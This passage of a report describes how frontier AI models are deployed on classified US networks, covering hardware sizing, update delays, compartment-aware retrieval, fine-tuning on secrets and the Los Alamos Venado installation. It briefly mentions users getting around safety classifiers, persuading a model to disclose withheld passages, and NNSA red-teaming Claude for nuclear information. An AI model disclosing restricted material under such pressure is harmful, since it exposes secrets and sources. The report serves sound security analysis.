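The minimum rises to 21 at two bytes per parameter and falls to six at half a byte, though such heavy compression can make answers worse. Many large models save computation by using only some of their parameters for each token, but the full set normally still has to be in memory.

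Eleven accelerators would leave 56 gigabytes free. The model also needs working memory for each conversation, mostly for the key-value cache, which stores intermediate results for the text so far. Guo and Tomlinson list this cache among the uses of an accelerator's fast memory. Its size varies widely between models. If it takes 100 kilobytes per token, an analyst who loads 100,000 tokens of reports (roughly 75,000 words) uses 10 gigabytes, so the free memory can serve only five such analysts at once.

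Accelerators commonly come eight to a server. Two servers have 1,536 gigabytes of memory, enough for the weights and about 50 of these long conversations. But if either server fails, the model stops, and an enclave can't rent a replacement from the public cloud. Adding a third server as a spare brings the total to 24 accelerators, more than twice the minimum.

### What isolation costs

A one-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to cross a link running at a steady ten gigabits per second. Even at a tenth of that speed, it takes a little over two hours, so copying explains almost none of the delay in getting new models. According to tianpan.co, changing the model in an ordinary cloud is a configuration change, while an air-gapped site needs a new signed bundle, another security review and another custody log.

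Patches for the serving software and drivers have to be transferred the same way. An outsider can't easily reach an unpatched server behind an air gap, but an insider can, and so can malicious code that arrived in an earlier bundle. A site that batches its patches into quarterly deliveries has less work to do but leaves its servers unpatched for longer.

The developer also loses its telemetry, the usage and error data that a service normally sends back. If the model fails on a document, the analyst can't forward it to the developer, because it may be Secret. Someone with a clearance must either reproduce the fault using unclassified text or send a cleared engineer to look at it.

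To make up for the lack of web search, an agency can send in news and public databases through a data diode. It has to choose these sources beforehand, so they may not cover an analyst's unexpected question.

Safety classifiers add a further complication. These separate programs, often smaller AI models, screen questions or answers and block some of them. On a public service, the developer can update them as soon as users discover a new way around them. In an enclave, somebody must ship each update and test it with the installed model, or the classifier may be months old while the main model is current. OpenAI has contractual control over its own classifiers, but their updates must still be shipped and tested. When Microsoft brought GPT-5.2 to its classified clouds, it listed better safety guardrails and better observability (the ability to see what a system is doing) among its plans for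 those clouds.

### How late the models arrive

Microsoft put GPT-4 on an isolated cloud for intelligence agencies in May 2024, about 14 months after the model became public. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) is dated December 11, 2025, and Microsoft put that model in its Secret and Top Secret clouds 35 days later, on January 15, 2026 (*Announcing GPT-5.2 Availability in Azure*, 2026).

Six days earlier, the Department of War (2026) had issued an AI strategy memo that called for the latest models to reach the military within 30 days of public release and made this a primary criterion for buying models. GPT-5.2 came within five days of the target, though "available" meant only that agencies could start using it once their own officials approved. Microsoft also said customer demand had accelerated the schedule, so this may have been faster than usual.

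A model can reach classified clouds before it reaches the unclassified government cloud. In late April 2026, three months after GPT-5.2 had reached the classified clouds, Microsoft still listed GPT-5.1 as the newest model series in its unclassified government cloud. Its commercial cloud had GPT-5.5 by early May. Microsoft's *Advancing trusted AI innovation with Agents and new Azure OpenAI models* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 arrived in the unclassified government cloud on September 9, but doesn't mention the Secret or Top Secret clouds.

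The Pentagon's unclassified platform, GenAI.mil, also had delays. Konkel and Kelley (2026) reported in *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* that OpenAI expected ChatGPT to appear there in early July. It arrived on August 31, about eight weeks late.

Sometimes the enclave has the wrong chips. In May 2026, officials described a chip shortage that kept the CIA and the National Security Agency (NSA) from testing or using the newest versions of ChatGPT on classified networks. Those versions needed Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which require liquid cooling and a lot of power. According to *White House approves $9B for spy agencies to catch up on AI* (2026), a New York Times story reprinted in The Philadelphia Inquirer, the White House approved a $9 billion request that still needed Congress's consent, and redirected $800 million for quicker purchases. Even with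 the money, the agencies faced a long wait because companies can't quickly convert an ordinary data center for classified work.

The White House let the NSA keep using Anthropic's Mythos model despite the Pentagon's dispute with the company, partly because the model could also run on the previous generation of chips. The hardware an agency already owns can evidently determine which model it uses, even when another part of the government would prefer otherwise.

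Replacing an installed model is slow too. When the Pentagon broke with Anthropic in early 2026, Scientific American reported that the changeover on classified networks could take months. About half a year later, Emil Michael estimated that 90% of the work had moved.

NSPM-11 gave agencies 120 days to revise their buying procedures and close the gap between what they can use and what the public can use. The White House also wanted them to start shared exchanges of data and models in that period, which several enclaves could reach. Agencies could then reuse a bundle that another had already checked, which would probably save more time than a faster link.

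A short delay can be useful because millions of public users will find some of a model's faults before an intelligence analyst depends on it. The Department of War rejects this caution in its memo, judging that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". That position is defensible for a summarizing tool, but less so for a system that helps choose targets. There is little reason to delay security patches once they have been tested.

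### Retrieval and access rights

An assistant that could search everything would let users get around need-to-know limits. Brian Raymond, a former CIA analyst quoted by German, gives the example of an analyst who covers Iraq. That analyst has no need to read reports from secret sources on Chinese military technology, but could ask such an assistant for the sources' real names.

Retrieval-augmented generation can enforce these limits if its designers build them in. The system divides documents into passages and turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question arrives, the system converts it the same way, finds the passages with the most similar vectors and gives them to the model along with the question. This similarity search doesn't take clearance into account. *How the Air Force Is Making AI Safe for the Battlefield* (Collins, 2026) relays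 a warning from Ron Wilcom, an executive at a technology contractor, that a retrieval system could give analysts documents they aren't allowed to see if it doesn't strictly enforce classification.

Wilcom recommends a single index in which every passage carries labels, with a strict filter that checks them against the user's permissions. He thinks a separate library for each group loses context and complicates operations. Separate libraries are less convenient, but with a single index, one wrong label or software bug can expose a document to everyone. Separate libraries seem worth the trouble for the few compartments where a leak could get someone killed, and filtering is more reasonable for the rest.

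The filter has to act before the model receives the text. Telling a model not to reveal a passage it has been given is a weak safeguard, because a persistent user may get the model to reveal it anyway. *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control* (2025) argues that a system should check the permissions of everyone involved before it gives the model any content. If an analyst asks for a draft email to two colleagues, the system should check the colleagues' permissions as well as the analyst's.

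*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a research review, describes a more selective method, which removes sensitive items from a document and passes on the rest. It could remove a source's name, for instance, but the remaining details might still identify the source if they describe a meeting that only three people attended.

The vectors need as much protection as the documents. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites 2023 research that recovered most of a passage's text from its vector, and concludes that anyone who can read the vector store can read the documents. Some designers scramble the vectors with a different secret transformation for each access policy. *Isolation Is Not Confidentiality* (2026) found that such schemes can keep the policies well separated and preserve search, but don't necessarily provide other kinds of security. An administrator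 of the vector store therefore needs the same clearances as someone who handles the files.

The Department of War's memo adds to the pressure on these filters by requiring any office that refuses a data request from the Pentagon's AI office to justify the refusal within seven days. Larger libraries give the model more to work with, but they also increase the harm a faulty filter can do.

### A question that spans two compartments

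In a hypothetical example, a compartment called ALDER contains reports from a human source in a foreign shipyard, and another called BIRCH contains intercepted messages. According to an ALDER report, repairs to a submarine will finish on Friday. A BIRCH intercept shows that the crew has ordered food for 90 days.

Dana has access to both compartments and asks when the submarine might leave and for how long. The filter passes both documents, and the model answers that the submarine could leave as early as Friday and be away for about three months. Lee, who has access only to ALDER, asks the same question. The model receives only the shipyard report, so it should answer that repairs finish on Friday and that it found nothing about the length of the voyage.

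Lee's answer needs careful wording, because saying that Lee lacked permission for a relevant BIRCH document would reveal that BIRCH has something on this submarine. To save computing time, a system may also cache answers and reuse them when someone repeats a question. A carelessly designed cache would be worse, because it could give Lee Dana's full answer.

Dana's answer needs both compartment markings because it draws on both documents. The system can suggest them by combining the labels on every passage it retrieved. This is safe, but if the search returned ten passages and the model used two, the answer could carry the restrictions of the eight unused passages and be almost impossible to share. Letting the model choose the relevant labels would reduce unnecessary markings but cause occasional leaks. A sensible default is to keep all the labels until a person has checked which passages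 the answer used.

An analyst needs to see the original documents behind an answer. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, told Fortune (2024) that analysts must be certain where information comes from. Retrieval makes this easier because the system can show the passages it retrieved next to the answer.

The combination may also be more sensitive than either document, because the repair date and the food order together show that the United States can predict the submarine's patrol. A filter that only compares labels won't detect this, so Dana or a classification officer has to.

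### Models trained on secrets

Retrieval leaves the model's weights unchanged. Fine-tuning changes them by training the model further on a smaller set of examples. If the examples are secret, parts of them can end up in the model, and a user may be able to extract them with the right questions.

For this reason, officials normally treat a model fine-tuned on secret data as secret itself. The cautious rule is to give it the highest classification found in its training data, along with all of that data's compartments. The model may have retained very little of the data, but nobody can reliably prove that a given secret is absent from a trillion weights. Summaries are marked by the same logic, but a person can read a summary to check what it contains.

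The Pentagon has been planning such training anyway. beSpacific's *Pentagon is planning for AI companies to train on classified data*, which quotes MIT Technology Review, describes a plan to pair a copy of a model with classified data in an accredited data center. An official expected this to make models more accurate at certain tasks. According to The Decoder, the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data, and company staff would see it only in rare cases and with a clearance. The Pentagon planned to test the method on unclassified data first.

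The resulting model can't go back to the developer's ordinary offices. When the developer releases a better base model, the agency must bring it in and repeat the secret training inside, so fine-tuning adds to the update delay. If the training data spans ALDER and BIRCH, Lee can't use the model, even for a question about ALDER.

Training a separate model for each access level would avoid that last problem, but *DOMBA* (2024) found that it can make the models substantially less useful, because each has less data to learn from. An adapter, a small set of extra weights that changes how the main model behaves, takes less computing to train. *Role-Aware Language Models for Secure and Contextualized Access Control in Organizations* (2025) describes a system called AdapterSwap, which keeps one adapter for each access level and selects the permitted ones when a user asks a question. The main model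 can then remain free of secrets. However, *Activation-Space Anchored Access Control for Multi-Class Permission Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the computing and maintenance work for such methods grows with the number of roles.

*SecureLLM* (2024) also combines separately trained parts and offers a proof that nothing leaks from data the user may not access. Its experiments used a small model, Llama-2-7B, to write database queries, a much simpler case than a frontier model with hundreds of overlapping compartments. For now, retrieval is better for facts that only some users may know. Fine-tuning makes more sense for general skills that everyone on the system may learn, such as reading a military message format.

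### One model for several levels

Running one model for both the Secret and Top Secret networks would be cheaper than running a separate one for each. Under the NIST definition that Collins cites, multi-level security lets one system hold information at different classification levels while each user sees only what they are authorized to see. The Air Force wants this for its AI systems.

The traditional secrecy rule for such systems is that people can't read above their level and information can't flow down to a lower one. *LLM Censorship* (2023) proposes giving each language model a single level that serves as both its clearance and its classification, but the paper's own rules reverse these restrictions because they protect integrity rather than secrecy. If an agency combined a single level with the secrecy rule, a model that handles Top Secret reports would itself be Top Secret, and users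 on the Secret network couldn't prompt it.

A model that has never trained on secrets could answer a Top Secret question, clear its memory and then answer a Secret one, because answering questions doesn't change its weights. But an approving official would have to trust the software that runs the model to keep the two levels apart. That software is large and frequently updated, and to use expensive chips efficiently, it processes many users' questions at once and keeps caches between requests. Separate machines avoid this problem because they have no connection to each other. Confidential computing, which hides data from a machine's operator while it is in use, may eventually make it easier to justify trusting the software.

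Until then, the straightforward solution is to run a separate copy of the model on each network. Under the assumptions above, Secret, Top Secret and one especially restricted network would need 72 accelerators instead of 24. Some would sit idle while analysts on another network waited, because nobody can temporarily reassign an accelerator from one network to another.

Agencies can use a data diode to copy Secret reports up to the Top Secret network, where an analyst cleared for both levels can search them together with Top Secret reports. An analyst on the Secret network uses a separate copy of the model with a smaller set of documents.

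## What have the US national laboratories built?

The best-documented delivery of a closed model to an isolated network was to Los Alamos National Laboratory, the nuclear weapons laboratory in New Mexico. In May 2025, an OpenAI representative arrived with armed guards and locked metal briefcases containing the weights of o3, a reasoning model that works through a problem in many steps before it answers. Staff installed it on Venado, a supercomputer with no connection to the wider internet. These details come from *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, by a Vox reporter who visited the laboratory in January 2026.

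### Venado

The delivery followed an agreement of January 30, 2025. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) announced that it would install OpenAI's latest o-series models on Venado, move the machine to a classified network and share it with the two other weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) adds that the company would work with Microsoft on the installation. It calls Microsoft OpenAI's preferred partner for computing infrastructure but doesn't explain what Microsoft would do on a computer the laboratory already ran. The announcements of the launch that August don't mention Microsoft, so its part may have been small.

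Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) built Venado in 2024 with 2,560 Nvidia Grace Hopper chips, each of which combines an ordinary processor with an accelerator, and another 920 chips that have only ordinary processors. Vox puts its speed at about 10 exaflops, or ten quintillion calculations per second. That figure must refer to the fast, approximate arithmetic that AI models use, because no supercomputer had reached 10 exaflops on the more exact arithmetic used to rank them by August 2025, when Venado ranked 19th in the world.

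By AI standards this is still a lot of hardware for one laboratory. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier estimate needed 24 accelerators, including those in a spare server, which is less than 1% of Venado's total. Such a model therefore fits easily in Venado's memory, and the number of people who can use it at once depends on how much of the machine the laboratory sets aside for it.

The date of Venado's move to the classified network is a little unclear. In May 2025, the laboratory's *Venado’s Yearlong Voyage Powers Vital AI Science* (2025) described the move as under way. Mark Chadwick, who oversees simulation and computation there, said the laboratory had always planned the move but had acted quickly because AI was advancing so fast. On August 28 the National Nuclear Security Administration, the Energy Department agency that oversees the weapons laboratories, announced that Venado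 had moved "earlier this year" and was running OpenAI's o-series models (NNSA, 2025). Los Alamos National Laboratory's version of the announcement (2025) named o3. Vox dates the move to August and suggests that scientists used the system for general research first.

The stated purposes changed. In January the laboratory listed disease treatment, energy, protection of the power grid, threat detection and fundamental physics. By August the examples were plutonium aging and guardrails against biological threats. Plutonium aging matters because the United States hasn't exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so it must use old test data, experiments and simulations to judge whether aging warheads still work.

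OpenAI had described the nuclear part of the work as reducing the risk of nuclear war and securing nuclear materials and weapons. It promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and advice from its own researchers with security clearances. Mike Lang, who directs the laboratory's National Security AI Office, suggested to Vox that AI could also help develop a less reactive high explosive and make weapon components cheaper and easier to manufacture. A safer explosive arguably fits OpenAI's description, but cheaper manufacture fits less easily. OpenAI's statement gives no criteria for the review, so outsiders can't tell whether such a project would need OpenAI's approval.

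Scientists at the three laboratories use the model from their desktop computers much as the public uses ChatGPT. Demand was overwhelming from the start, according to Gary Grider, the laboratory's director for high-performance computing. "I was surprised how fast people became dependent on it," he told Vox. The model shares a network with weapons data but can't read all of it. Grider showed the reporter a library of magnetic tapes holding nuclear data so sensitive that the laboratory keeps it off any accessible network.

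### What runs there now

Los Alamos appears not to have named any later model for Venado. Its August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, still lists the machine among the laboratory's main strengths, for work including materials discovery, computer code and energy security, but doesn't identify the models on it.

NVIDIA names one newer program, the Universal Research and Scientific Agent (URSA). This Los Alamos framework lets an AI model propose hypotheses, plan experiments, launch simulations and use the results to choose the next step. NVIDIA says URSA runs on Venado and will also run on Mission and Vision, two supercomputers now on order. NVIDIA doesn't specify which language model does the reasoning, or whether URSA has worked on weapons problems.

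The laboratory may have installed newer OpenAI models without announcing them. It may also lack suitable chips, since the newest versions of ChatGPT needed Grace Blackwell chips in May 2026 and Venado's are one generation older. If o3 is still the main model there, weapons scientists have an older model than GPT-5.2, which Microsoft offered on its Secret and Top Secret clouds in January 2026.

### Why a weapons laboratory suits the job, and where it doesn't

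Los Alamos already had most of what an agency would otherwise have to build. Venado shares a 44,000-square-foot hall with five other supercomputers, and the laboratory has cleared space for two more. The hall has the power and cooling that are hard to add to an ordinary secure room. The operators are used to running large machines for classified work, and many of the scientists who want to use the model already have clearances.

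The laboratory also has data that would be hard to move elsewhere. The United States conducted more than 1,000 nuclear tests between 1945 and 1992, and copying the records to a company's cloud would be much harder to justify than bringing a model to them. CSIS points out that the laboratories can also generate new data by simulating reactors, decaying materials and weapons effects in fine detail. A model could suggest which simulation to run, and the results could then help train a better model. AI developers are running short of good training data, so they have a reason to cooperate beyond the value of the contract.

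A supercomputer is less convenient for running a chatbot. The laboratory buys it as one large machine and keeps it for years, while developers release new models every few months. According to Vox, the average supercomputer now lasts three to five years, down from five to six. A cloud company can buy newer accelerators in smaller batches and move customers to them gradually.

The model also has to share the machine with simulations. Los Alamos uses Venado to simulate how a weapon would behave under unusual stress, which Grider described as giving the weapon "the disease that we want" and then blowing it up in a thousand different ways. A large simulation can usually wait in a queue and then occupy many chips for hours or days, but someone typing a question expects an answer within seconds. Chips reserved for questions may sit idle at night, but if operators lend them to a simulation, the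 first users of the morning could have to wait.

In 2024, Los Alamos staff described Venado to Nextgov/FCW as a machine for both public and classified research (*Los Alamos charts a new path on AI research with Venado launch*, 2024). According to Vox, moving it to the secure network cut off several scientific projects already under way. A laboratory can't easily switch a machine back and forth between public and classified work because classified data may remain on its drives.

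Venado's users are also researchers, and a system that suits them may not suit a military headquarters. A materials scientist can wait a day if the system is down for maintenance, but a naval staff tracking a submarine may not be able to. The Energy Department also has separate clearances and rules for nuclear secrets, which make Venado harder to lend to another agency. It is therefore a good model for other research laboratories but a poor one for the Pentagon's everyday work.

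CSIS also objects that American officials could mistake the theft of a company's AI technology for reconnaissance of the nuclear arsenal. If a foreign spy service broke into a laboratory's less restricted systems solely to steal that technology, officials might respond far more harshly than they would to ordinary commercial espionage. CSIS suggests that this risk may deter some attackers but also makes a dangerous misunderstanding more likely. The argument applies mainly to the unclassified systems around an enclave, such as those where staff prepare data, because attackers can reach them more easily. It is a reason to keep AI development and nuclear support work on separate systems even when both are unclassified.

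### Testing models for nuclear and biological danger

The laboratories had begun working with AI developers on safety before Venado received a model. In April 2024 NNSA experts began red-teaming Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which meant trying to provoke it into revealing dangerous nuclear information. The work had to be done in a secret setting because a tester who knows how a weapon works can't confirm on an open network that an answer is correct. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a top secret environment. The claim is plausible, since Microsoft's isolated GPT-4 service became public that May, but claims to be first are difficult to check when the work is classified.

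Anthropic, NNSA and the laboratories later built a classifier that sorts conversations about nuclear subjects into worrying and harmless ones. In *Nuclear safeguards for AI*, Anthropic reports 96% accuracy in preliminary testing and says it already uses the classifier on Claude's traffic. A single accuracy figure combines missed dangers with false alarms, which have very different consequences. Real traffic also probably contains a much smaller share of dangerous conversations than a test set does, so a larger share of the conversations flagged in use could be false alarms.

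Los Alamos did similar work with OpenAI on biology. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2024) announced the study that July as the first evaluation of its kind. Novices performed laboratory tasks that included getting *E. coli* bacteria to produce insulin and then purifying it. OpenAI supplied the models and the laboratory designed the experiments. The laboratory's later summary concluded that AI can improve novices' ability to perform complex biological experiments, for good purposes or bad. Tests like this require a wet laboratory and people who can recognize a dangerous experiment, which most AI companies lack, but the model doesn't need to run in an enclave.

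Under a broader arrangement with Anthropic, Lawrence Livermore made Claude for Enterprise, a version of the chatbot for organizations, available to the whole laboratory in July 2025. Washington Technology's *Anthropic’s Claude for Enterprise expands deployment at Lawrence Livermore* (2025) lists nuclear deterrence among the research fields, along with energy, materials and climate science. This does not show that Livermore has a system like Venado. Plenty of research relevant to deterrence is unclassified, and the use of an ordinary business chatbot is weak evidence that anyone has moved its weights into an enclave.

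### Has the science improved?

The public evidence about classified work on Venado consists of press statements and interviews. NNSA credits the machine's first year with "remarkable scientific breakthroughs" in materials, DNA and disease treatment, and the resilience of the power grid. That work mostly came before o3 arrived, and much of it used a different kind of AI. For example, Danny Perez's group at Los Alamos trained models on quantum-mechanical calculations to predict the energy of different arrangements of atoms (Los Alamos National Laboratory, 2025). These models make it easier to explore unfamiliar materials, but they have little in common with a chatbot. Venado's early successes therefore show that the hardware is useful for science but provide little evidence about what a language model adds.

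The boldest claims are predictions. Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer, said in the August 2025 announcement that work that once took years could take months. In July 2026, NNSA's administrator, Brandon Williams, spoke of cutting discovery time "from months to minutes" with supercomputers that the laboratory had not yet received (NNSA, 2026).

In NVIDIA's published tests, its new Vera processor ran URSA's workloads seven times as fast as the processors in Crossroads, an older Los Alamos supercomputer, and ran Branson, an open-source simulation of heat transfer, more than three times as fast. A faster agent can try more ideas in a day, but these tests don't measure the quality of those ideas.

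The laboratories have a reason for saying so little, since a new finding about plutonium may be secret. But they could publish some measurements without revealing anything about weapons, such as how often experts accept the model's analysis, or how long a routine coding task takes with and without it. Heavy demand shows that scientists find the tool convenient. It is weaker evidence that their results are better, because people also come to depend on tools whose mistakes they don't notice.

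### On order, under construction and only announced

The Energy Department has announced so many AI projects that it is hard to track which ones exist. The table covers only machines and sites.

| Project | State in late 2026 | Kind of work |
|---|---|---|
| Venado, Los Alamos | Running | Classified |
| Starlight, Los Alamos | Due before the end of 2026 | First part of Mission |
| Mission, Los Alamos | On order; full deployment in 2027–28 | Classified only |
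| Vision, Los Alamos | On order; full deployment in 2027–28 | Unclassified science |
| Veritas, Los Alamos | On order; due alongside Mission and Vision | Laboratory's own research program |
| High Performance Data Facility, Jefferson Lab | Under construction since June 2026 | Open science |
| Paducah, Kentucky | Developer chosen in July 2026 | Commercial data center |
| Portsmouth, Ohio | Announced in March 2026 | Commercial data center |
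| Savannah River, South Carolina | Contractor chosen | AI data center; users not specified |

Mission and Vision will largely solve the problem created by Venado's move, because Los Alamos will have one large AI machine for classified work and another for unclassified work. Mission will replace Crossroads for classified weapons simulations, and Vision will take over the open science that Venado used to do. In *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), the laboratory expects each new accelerator to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one of Venado's.

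The schedule has slipped, or at least become vaguer. In August 2025, Los Alamos planned to have a new AI machine for basic science in 2026. Vox expected both Mission and Vision in the summer of 2026. By July 2026, the laboratory expected only a first test server that summer and Starlight, a two-rack system, later in the year. Open-science users who lost Venado in 2025 may wait two years or more for its full replacement.

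Los Alamos also wants to build its own models. Its August 2026 fact sheet proposes using the laboratory's experimental records, including data from weapons tests, to "build frontier-class AI models for defense and research". This is still an aspiration. The fact sheet comes from the laboratory's government affairs office, which is seeking sustained investment, and it gives no date or budget. Such a model would also be far harder to share than o3, because the cautious rule would treat any weights trained on weapons data as secret.

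Other laboratories are buying large systems. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia unveils Vera Rubin supercomputers for Los Alamos National Laboratory* counted seven Energy Department supercomputer contracts for Nvidia and two new ones for AMD. Most of this hardware has no announced connection to secret frontier models. The new computing center at Jefferson Lab in Virginia, for instance, will use AI to search scientific data from the department's research centers, as Cox (2026) reported in *Jefferson Lab breaks ground on powerful new computing center*.

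### The Genesis Mission

Many of these projects now carry the Genesis Mission name. President Trump launched the mission by executive order in late 2025 to combine the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI into one platform and to double the productivity of American science and engineering within a decade. The order compares the mission's urgency to that of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. Lang told Vox that he thinks it is a mistake to call AI a weapon or its development an arms race.

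Most of the Genesis Mission is research funding. Its first-year total had reached 297 projects by October 2026, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). Los Alamos and Sandia lead 13 of them, on subjects such as fusion, nuclear fuel and critical minerals, according to Horwath's *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (2026). The department includes national security among the program's goals, but funding fusion research does not put a model on a classified network. Horwath calls Genesis a $5 billion program, while Vox described it as a $320 million initiative. The smaller figure probably covers only the first round of funding.

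In October 2026, Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and others pledged AI tools and computing credits worth $2.4 billion to the Genesis Mission (Wilkinson, 2026, *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*). The companies set the prices used to value the credits, so the pledge isn't comparable to $2.4 billion in cash. The Pentagon had planned to finish removing Anthropic's models from its classified work only days earlier, but the Energy Department evidently didn't treat that dispute as a reason to turn down the company's help.

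Darío Gil, the under secretary who leads Genesis, wants to create an "Internet of Science". He has also rejected reports that his office is diverting research funds to the program, according to Zhang (2026), in *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*. Genesis tries to make data more useful by connecting laboratories, universities and companies, whereas an enclave protects data by limiting connections.

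When the administration proposed an American Science Cloud, a shared system for scientific data, CSIS warned that attackers who can't get into a weapons laboratory may steal the same data from a partner with weaker security. CSIS recommends verifying every member's identity and keeping the most sensitive data inside the laboratories. Someone still has to decide which data is sensitive before sharing it.

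### Private data centers on government land

The largest construction plans are for commercial data centers on Energy Department land. In July 2026 the department chose the investment firm Brookfield to develop and operate one at the former uranium enrichment plant in Paducah, Kentucky. The project would cost $100 billion and include its own gas power plant and battery storage, according to *Kentucky uranium enrichment site is being transformed into AI campus* (2026), an Associated Press story. The department had announced a similar plan for its Portsmouth plant in Ohio that March. Both sites are still being decontaminated.

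*US To Build $100 Billion AI Data Centre* (Pandey, 2026) gives Paducah's planned capacity as 1.8 gigawatts. If each accelerator needed two kilowatts, including its share of the cooling and other equipment, that would power 900,000 accelerators, about 350 times as many as Venado has. The government's own AI machines are small compared with what private companies plan to build.

Government ownership of the land doesn't make these sites enclaves. A private company will run the Paducah campus, and its tenants could be ordinary commercial customers. The department might later reserve a building there for classified work, with its own guards, network and approvals, but that would be a separate project. Savannah River may be closer to the weapons program, because NNSA itself chose the contractor Amentum for an AI data center and energy project there.

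Some of these plans will not be carried out. In April 2025 the administration proposed a private data center on the land of a renewable energy laboratory in Colorado, as Alvarez (2025) reported in *Trump plans AI data center on NREL land near Boulder*. That October the Energy Department promoted two sites at Oak Ridge, Tennessee. By August 2026 it had shifted its focus to Kentucky and Ohio and was not accepting the Oak Ridge proposals it had requested, according to Pounds in *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

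## What have cloud companies and contractors built for classified AI?

Few agencies own a supercomputer like Venado, so most rent computing capacity. A cloud company may run data centers set aside for classified work or deliver a boxed system that the agency keeps on its own site. Under a newer plan, a company that specializes in renting out accelerators would install them inside a SCIF.

### Cloud regions for secret work

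A cloud region is a group of data centers that a provider runs as one unit. A classified region uses much the same software as a public one but has separate machines, separate networks, and staff with security clearances. Amazon Web Services (AWS) has the longest record. It won a $600 million contract from the CIA in 2013 to serve the intelligence agencies and opened its first Secret region in 2017, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry’s classified workloads* (2026). It also runs several Top Secret regions, and in late 2025 it announced a second Secret region.

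The Secret cloud meets both the Pentagon's IL6 rules and the intelligence agencies' ICD 503. Customers connect over a dedicated line from their own network and pay for what they use. AWS advertises that customers can start "hundreds or thousands of servers in minutes". That may well be true of ordinary servers, but an isolated region has only its own accelerators, so once they are all in use, other customers have to wait for AWS to install more.

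Microsoft has Secret and Top Secret clouds of the same kind, and Oracle also sells isolated government regions. William Chappell, a Microsoft technology chief, told Bloomberg that the company had spent 18 months on its May 2024 GPT-4 service, including overhauling an existing AI supercomputer in Iowa. The model could read files but not learn from them.

That service was working in May 2024, but the intelligence agencies still had to test and accredit it. Authorization for the Top Secret cloud came in early 2025, and FedScoop reported then that agencies could use the newer GPT-4o there. The Pentagon then approved the service for Secret data in early February, according to Microsoft (2025).

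### Boxed systems on the agency's own site

Google's main classified product, Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped, is a set of servers that runs Google's cloud software with no connection to Google or the internet. Agencies can install it in their own secure buildings and, MeriTalk reports, host and control it themselves. Google Cloud's *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* announced approval for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret military work. In May 2025, the Pentagon granted IL6 authorization to the product and a smaller appliance, according to Palmer (2025), a Google vice president.

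Google Cloud's *DoD compliance scope for Distributed Cloud air-gapped* lists what the IL6 authorization covers, including servers with GPUs, the Gemini Pro and Gemini Flash models, translation, audit logs and a pricing calculator. The authorization also covers hardware security modules, which are devices that store encryption keys and use them without releasing them, so an agency can keep its keys in the same room as its data.

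A boxed system suits a headquarters that wants to control who enters the machine room, or a site with an unreliable network link. However, the agency has to supply the room, power, cooling and cleared operators. It must also buy enough accelerators for peak demand, because the box has no more of them when a crisis doubles the number of analysts using it. A portable appliance can't hold the two dozen accelerators estimated earlier for a trillion-parameter model, so it has to run a smaller model.

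Some developers restrict where their models can run. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon is cloud-only, according to ExecutiveGov, and keeps OpenAI's cleared engineers and safety researchers involved. The company refuses to put its models on edge devices, meaning computers in the field, because it worries this could lead to autonomous lethal weapons. It evidently lets at least one government customer run a model outside a commercial cloud, since o3 runs on a supercomputer at Los Alamos.

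### Rented accelerators inside a SCIF

CoreWeave rents accelerators to large AI developers. On July 30, 2026, it announced a plan with Leidos, a defense contractor, to offer the same kind of cloud to the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies from data centers accredited as SCIFs (CoreWeave, 2026). CoreWeave would provide the machines, storage, networking and software. Leidos would support the accreditation, run cyber operations and connect the cloud to the agencies' own systems.

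The companies want agencies to train and fine-tune models there as well as run them. This could suit the Pentagon's plan to train models on classified data, because training needs many accelerators for a limited time and an agency may not want to own them afterward.

As far as the announcement shows, none of CoreWeave and Leidos's classified AI cloud exists yet. The announcement describes features as "envisioned" and gives no site, opening date or customer. The amount of computing will depend on what agencies need and what Congress funds. CoreWeave also has commercial reasons for the plan, since most of its revenue comes from a few very large customers (Constantin, 2026, *CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies*).

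### Who owns what

| Design | Building | Machines | Software | Encryption keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified cloud region | Usually the cloud company; details seldom public | Cloud company | Cloud company's platform; developer's model | Depends on the service; customers can often manage their own |
| Boxed system | Agency, or a host it chooses | Supplied by the vendor; ownership depends on the contract | Vendor's platform and model | In hardware inside the system, which the agency can control |
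| CoreWeave and Leidos plan | Not announced | CoreWeave | CoreWeave's platform, integrated by Leidos | Not announced |

A customer who controls the encryption keys can make stored files unreadable to anyone else, including the cloud company. But the machine has to decrypt the files before it can work on them, so the keys alone don't stop an operator from looking at what is in memory. AWS claims that nobody, including its own staff and the model's developer, can see questions, answers or weights during inference on GovCloud, its cloud for sensitive unclassified work. The claim doesn't cover AWS's Secret and Top Secret regions.

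The agency and the model developer each want to control the keys to their own secrets, which are the agency's documents and the developer's weights. Public descriptions of these products include a good deal about the keys to the documents but very little about the keys to the weights.

### The May 2026 agreements

On May 1, 2026, the Pentagon announced agreements with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and AWS to put AI on its classified networks. It added Oracle a few hours later. SpaceX was included because it now owns xAI, which develops the Grok models. The Pentagon said all eight companies would provide resources for both IL6 and IL7.

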